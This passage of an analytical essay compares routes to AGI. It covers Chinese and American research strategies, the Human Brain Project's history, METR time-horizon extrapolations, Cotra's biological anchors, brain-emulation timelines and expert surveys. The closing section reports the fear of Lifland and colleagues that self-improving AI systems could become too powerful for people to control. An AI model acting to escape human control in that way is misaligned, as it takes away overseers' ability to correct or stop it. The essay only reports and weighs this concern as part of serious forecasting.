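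The review shows that prominent Chinese researchers know about these problems and that some are working on alternatives. But several of the 24 papers are about understanding or improving language models. One adapts them to specialised subjects, and another surveys how they learn from examples in a prompt. American researchers write many papers like these. Without a matching search of American work, the review can't show that Chinese researchers are more sceptical or more varied in their approaches.

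The team's December 2025 study of embodied AI has a similar gap, since it counts papers by Chinese institutions but gives no American count. Tsinghua University published the most, with 43 papers between January 2022 and September 2025. The rise in papers over that period is good evidence of growing interest in China.

Published plans can't settle the matter either, because they rarely show how much money reached a laboratory or what the staff did with it. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, wrote in DigiChina's forum that China's new Five-Year Plan is "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

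The Chinese routes also overlap. In November 2023 China's industry ministry told developers of humanoid robots to begin by building a robot "brain" based on large AI models. In 2025 a team of UBTech humanoids worked in a Zeekr car factory using a model based on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. If these language-model brains proved inadequate, China's investment in robot bodies would be a weaker hedge than the list of routes suggests.

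There are plenty of American counterexamples. Tesla and Figure AI build humanoid robots, while Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and Generalist develop software for robots. Arab News reports that American companies lead in some of the most advanced robot AI. Generalist says its GEN-1.5 model completed about 60% of simple tasks after watching a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The US government also funds large brain-mapping projects, and its defence agencies gave Zhu Songchun many grants while he worked in California, which helped him develop one of the best-known alternatives to language models.

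"Monoculture" is therefore an exaggeration if it means that Americans have no other routes, but it is much more accurate as a description of where most of the money and attention go. Hannas and colleagues quote the AI researcher François Chollet's complaint that language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and say that commercial dominance has already made it harder for American academics to pursue other approaches. The Carnegie Endowment also finds that American interest in embodied AI comes mostly from private companies, whereas in China it extends to the government and universities.

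That difference partly reflects who pays. Chorzempa finds the two countries' AI plans strikingly similar. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to develop it and spread its use quickly. They differ most over the role of the state. American policy relies more on removing obstacles for companies, which tend to choose routes that can earn money soon.

In a separate article, CSET researchers advise other countries to adopt several approaches to AI and support them with national resources, rather than simply shift everything from one approach to another. This is sensible, but they don't say how much each approach should get. American investors already pay for robotics, so public money would probably add more in areas with few customers, such as mapping brains or finding out how synapses change. A government would also have to wait longest for results in those areas.

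### The Human Brain Project

Europe has already spent a large amount of public money on a promise to simulate the brain. The Human Brain Project began in 2013 as one of two long-term research programmes that the European Union hoped would also boost industry (the other was on graphene). Its aims included new tools for neuroscience, a better understanding of brain diseases and computers modelled on the brain. But it became famous because its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, promised that it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

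Many neuroscientists thought this was far-fetched. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience research, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a protest letter to the European Commission, saying the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course.

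An independent committee recommended setting clearer goals and restoring the research that the leaders had cut. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive with a larger group. The project then moved towards shared tools, and in 2016 it launched six platforms for simulation, computing, robotics and other purposes. It later combined its technologies in a service called EBRAINS, which scientists anywhere can use to find brain data and run simulations.

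The project never simulated a whole human brain, but it produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and identified six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex. It also built a map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The team generated this map algorithmically from microscope images, so it isn't a wiring diagram of one person's hippocampus. A clinical trial with 356 participants has been testing whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start.

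The Commission originally promised the Human Brain Project €1 billion, but the project received €607 million over ten years, including €406 million from the EU. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 155 institutions and 3,137 publications. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that outside experts praised the project's atlases, simulation platforms and brain-inspired computing. EBRAINS continues the project's work, so it has a reason to emphasise the praise.

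Critics wanted more from such a big project. The theoretical neurophysicist Fred Wolf, who signed the 2014 letter and left, said he would have expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said he could see "bits of the brain" but not the brain. The project may have produced useful neuroscience while doing little to achieve its most famous goal.

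This is the clearest case in which the way research was described probably helped it get funded. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that the project would have received the money without some "ridiculously ambitious goal". After it was funded, the goal influenced the work much less. Hundreds of scientists had their own questions about the brain, most of which didn't require a complete simulation.

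The project's failure to simulate a brain is only weak evidence against emulation. In 2013 nobody had a complete map of even an adult fly's brain, so the team lacked most of the measurements needed to copy a human brain faithfully. The failure is better evidence about how governments should fund emulation. The Commission paid in four phases and made laboratories compete for grants in each one, which gave it a chance to demand changes in 2015. But without an agreed test for an emulation, counting publications was much easier than measuring progress towards the original promise.

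## How the assumed route changes forecasts of AGI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had helped write some of the first symbolic programs, which proved theorems in logic, and he expected the same approach to lead to general intelligence. By 1985 symbolic programs had become more useful, but they fell far short of what he had predicted.

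Most forecasts of AGI, like Simon's, depend on an assumed route, which forecasters often leave unstated. Extrapolating from language models can give a date in 2027, while extrapolating from brain mapping gives the late 2040s at the earliest. Forecasters who arrive at such different dates may agree on all the data and disagree only about which data matter.

### Extending the language-model trend

The best-known trend in information models comes from METR, the group that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

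$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $k$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task is and not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so the extrapolation is

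$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{27}\right) \approx 2.6 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2.6 \times 3.6 \approx 9.5 \text{ months}$$

That gives a date around September 2027. Small changes to the calculation move the date a long way:

| Start and target | Doubling time | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours to a working month | 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| 27 hours to a working month, at roughly the average pace of 2019–2025 | 7 months | 18 |
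| 5.4 hours to a working month | 3.6 months | 18 |
| 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours | 3.6 months | 22 |

The 5.4 hours in the third row illustrates how much shorter tasks must be if the user wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. With $k$ at 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 5.4 hours.

The starting point is also uncertain, because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The same extrapolation would take about 18 months from the low end of that interval and about 5 months from the high end.

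The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, show how hard it is to predict even a year ahead. In January 2026 her median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was far too low and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but METR had introduced harder tasks by then, so the estimate doesn't show which forecast was better.

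### A month of what kind of work?

The extrapolation also treats a month of METR's tasks as a month of ordinary work, which METR warns against. Its older suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear instructions and answers that a program can grade. The people who set the benchmark times were skilled but knew as little about each task as a new hire would, so an employee who already knows the code and the customers could often finish sooner.

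Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to show much about automating real jobs. None requires working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. These are reasonable objections to treating the horizon as a measure of employability, but Witkin goes too far in doubting that we can learn anything of substance from it. A rise from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months is a large improvement even on artificial tasks.

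It is less clear whether the improvement extends to other work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

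AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

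Fitting METR's formula to those four success rates gives a rough horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below 27 hours, but the horizon still doubled about every five months. At that pace it would reach a working month in about 31 months, or the spring of 2029. So switching from benchmark tasks to OpenAI's own work delays the forecast date by over a year and a half, even though the assumed route is the same.

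Reliability seems to be improving much more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam concedes that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. The stronger part of the argument is that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. If that continues, people will still have to check agents' work on short tasks even as agents take on longer projects.

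Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show what horizon amounts to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) say it is unclear which horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would. Cotra suggests the threshold could be lower than a month, because people usually split long projects into parts that take days or weeks. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to do projects of any length by dividing up the work. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

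### When AI speeds up its own development

A straight extrapolation could also underestimate future progress, which should accelerate if AI helps researchers build better AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

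*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their group, the AI Futures Project, had published a forecast in which even the most aggressive member's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

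In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi thinks 2027 is possible but puts the chance below 50%. The group deserves credit for changing their minds and publishing their earlier miss. But a median that moves three years in three months could move back just as fast, and much of the new evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Developers can't keep raising their spending at that rate forever.

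These forecasts still favour the information-model route, but less strongly than forecasts that simply extrapolate a trend. Automated researchers could discover something language models lack, or improve robots and brain models. How much they would speed up progress depends on how much of the remaining work they could do on a computer. Developing better training algorithms takes mostly computing power, whereas robots have to handle real objects and brain researchers have to prepare real tissue. A forecaster who expects automated research to speed up everything equally is therefore assuming that AGI requires little physical work.

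### Using the brain as a yardstick

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that became known as "biological anchors". The report estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Trends in benchmark scores were of little help, so she used the brain to estimate how much computing the training would take.

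1. She started with an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, with plausible values at least a hundred times higher or lower.
2. She guessed that a machine-learning model with similar abilities would need about ten times as many, because engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's.
3. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a model.
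4. She projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and found the year in which the training would become affordable.

The third step is by far the most uncertain. A person who reaches 30 has lived for about $10^9$ seconds, so if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, the brain estimate suggests

$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

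before any allowance for worse algorithms. At the other extreme, a developer might have to repeat the work of evolution, which Cotra put at about $10^{41}$ operations.

She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data neural networks need. Suppose a model uses $10^{16}$ operations a second and needs $10^{14}$ training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes $10^{30}$ operations. If the model has to act for 1,000 seconds before it gets feedback, training takes $10^{33}$. Much of the disagreement about the date is about how long each example has to be, which is also part of the dispute about whether AI must learn from long experience.

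In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that developers could train it mostly on short tasks. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people did remotely at the time. That is a different milestone, so only part of the change from 2040 reflects a change of mind. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 she said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she was not giving a new median.

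Despite its name, the report forecasts AGI through machine learning and uses the brain only as a benchmark for computing power. Someone who thinks only brain emulation will work can't use it to estimate when AGI will arrive, because cheap computing wouldn't supply the missing knowledge of the brain's wiring and learning rules.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a brain's computing power is a poor guide to what a machine needs, because brains and machines use computing power so differently. The result of a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec supports this objection. Moravec predicted that before 2010 supercomputers would match the brain's computing power, which he estimated at about 10 trillion operations a second. They reached that speed around 2000, but general intelligence didn't follow.

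Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around $2\times10^{25}$ operations, and even the largest training runs since then are probably well below $10^{30}$. If AI automates most research within a few years, it will have needed much less computing than the middle estimates from Cotra's anchors, which may otherwise turn out to have been about right.

### Dates for emulation

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million computer could run a human brain at different levels of biological detail: 2019 with simple spiking neurons, 2033 with detailed electrical models of each neuron, 2044 if the emulation also had to track the cell's chemistry, and 2111 if it had to follow individual molecules. They concluded that if the electrical detail was enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

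Hardware has fallen behind the schedule in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which estimated that emulating a human brain with simple spiking neurons would need $10^{18}$ operations a second. Forty of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $1 million at $25,000 each, do about $2.7\times10^{15}$ operations of the relevant kind a second, nearly 400 times less than that estimate. More efficient software reduces the shortfall, but missing biological data is the bigger obstacle, so a hardware trend can only give the earliest possible date for emulation.

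Schons gives more recent estimates that include collecting the data, and describes the mouse and human figures as optimistic:

| Brain | Date | Cost | Date with the delays Schons considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 2040s |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

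The costs could also be ten times higher. Schons makes the mouse and human estimates conditional on the successful emulation of a small brain, so they aren't medians. If emulating a small brain had a 70% chance of success, and the mouse and human emulations each had a 70% chance once the previous step had succeeded, the chance of emulating a human brain would be about 34%.

Schons says in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. An emulation in the 2030s would therefore depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which Schons calls speculative.

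Most people who compare the two fields expect AGI to arrive before a human emulation. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the work enough to deliver an emulation almost immediately afterwards, because dozens of steps have to happen in order and many depend on chemistry. An AGI could design the experiments and trace the neurons quickly, but it could speed up imaging only by building more microscopes. If 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year, doing it in three months would take 64,000.

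Human emulation would probably come at least about a year after AGI, because it would require laboratory experiments and a trial run on a mouse. Its date therefore depends on when a rival route reaches AGI. Someone who expects AGI from language models in 2028 could reasonably expect the first human emulation in the early 2030s, whereas someone who expects language models to stall should expect it in the late 2040s or much later.

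### Brooks, LeCun and the case for waiting

People who think AGI needs a body or new ideas usually give later dates. When the writer Martin Ford interviewed leading AI researchers for a 2018 book, he asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen of them answered, and the average was 2099. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who made the classic case that intelligence needs a body, said 2200.

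Brooks has also made predictions that people can check sooner. On 1 January 2018 he published a dated list, which he reviews every year. Many entries name the earliest year in which something could happen:

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | What has happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | 2023 | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though it had a limited memory |
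| A widely accepted "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Language models are the obvious candidate, but they use deep learning |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No such product is in general use |
| Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | 2030 | Robots still handle unfamiliar objects unreliably |
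| An AI system with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Today's models still mostly start afresh |

His caution about robots has held up well so far, but AI language ability arrived about as early as he thought possible, or slightly earlier. A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right than a specific date, because a forecaster can be far too pessimistic and not be proved wrong for decades.

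Optimistic forecasts about machines in the physical world have been less accurate. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but the company didn't start even a small service until 2025.

Yann LeCun's record is mixed. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because no text explains this. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly. He was wrong about what text can teach, but his broader claim, that AGI needs a better model of the world than text can supply, is harder to test with one question.

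LeCun expects human-level AI sooner than his criticism of language models might suggest. In October 2024 he said it would take years, if not a decade. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. With about three years left, language models are still central to the strongest systems. If a new architecture replaces them by 2030 and learns much more efficiently, LeCun will have been right about the route, even if someone else predicted the date more accurately.

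Forecasters who think AGI requires a new idea have no trend to extrapolate. They can look at how often such ideas have arrived in the past, but there are too few examples to give a precise rate. If a necessary breakthrough had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be about 13.5 years. At 10% a year, it would be about 6.6 years. Nobody can tell from the history of AI which of these rates is closer to the truth, so a precise date that depends on a breakthrough deserves little confidence.

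### Asking researchers

Surveys can show how common each view is, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was about the route to AGI, not the date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years from a new method. "Current approaches" is also vague. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was only just becoming a major part of training, so some respondents may have thought only of bigger models and more text. The majority may have been right about those, but their answer seems much less likely to be right if "current approaches" includes everything developers now do to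 language models.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with replies from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Roughly one in seven of those invited took part. The survey asked about dates without naming a route, and it put much the same question in two ways:

| What machines would be able to do without human help | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
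| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts therefore can't reflect a real difference in technology. Different respondents answered the two questions, and they probably pictured different things, perhaps a list of separate skills when asked about tasks and a complete replacement for a surgeon when asked about occupations.

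The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, where it was 2060. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. People who publish in machine learning know current methods well but aren't necessarily good at forecasting. These surveys are good evidence that researchers disagreed and that many doubted scaling, but weak evidence about the date. All of them came before the results of 2026.

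### Adding physical work to the definition

Both of Grace's questions covered physical work, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecast for late 2027 concerns white-collar work. A person could therefore consistently accept that forecast and a much later date for "every task".

One question on the forecasting website Metaculus defines a weak form of AGI through tests that a computer program could pass. Another adds, among other things, that the system must be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Forecasters have generally put the second milestone several years after the first.

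Experts at the World Robot Conference said that embodied AI was at least five years behind language models. If AI could do all white-collar work in 2028, that lag would mean AI could not also do physical work until 2033 or later. The lag could shrink if automated researchers improved robot software, but factories would still have to build the robots. A forecaster who defines AGI by something like the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home, has to estimate progress in robotics even if they think bodies have nothing to do with intelligence.

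### Capability dates and dates for effects

Many people want to know when AGI will arrive because they want to know when it will change their lives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that these dates could be very different. They consider AI transformative, but expect how fast people and organisations change to limit its effects more than how fast capabilities improve. Their article announces a new research organisation devoted to such bottlenecks, so they have an interest in presenting the subject as important.

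In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the longer argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguished between inventing a method, building applications with it and getting people to adopt them. Each happens at its own speed, and they expected the largest economic effects to take decades.

Suppose a new drug takes two years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approval. An AI that made the research 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over eight. To cut it much further, people would have to run trials differently, or regulators would have to accept other evidence. Better models could help produce that evidence, but regulators would still decide whether to accept it.

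The process Lifland and colleagues forecast has fewer of these obstacles. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, without asking a regulator or retraining a large workforce. Their dates and Kapoor's slower timetable could therefore both be right, if AI research is automated years before most hospitals or factories change much. The two groups disagree about what happens after that. Lifland and colleagues fear that AI systems which improve themselves could soon become too powerful for people to control, and that slow adoption elsewhere would then offer little protection. Kapoor and colleagues reject the view that superintelligence will simply remove such bottlenecks. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform.
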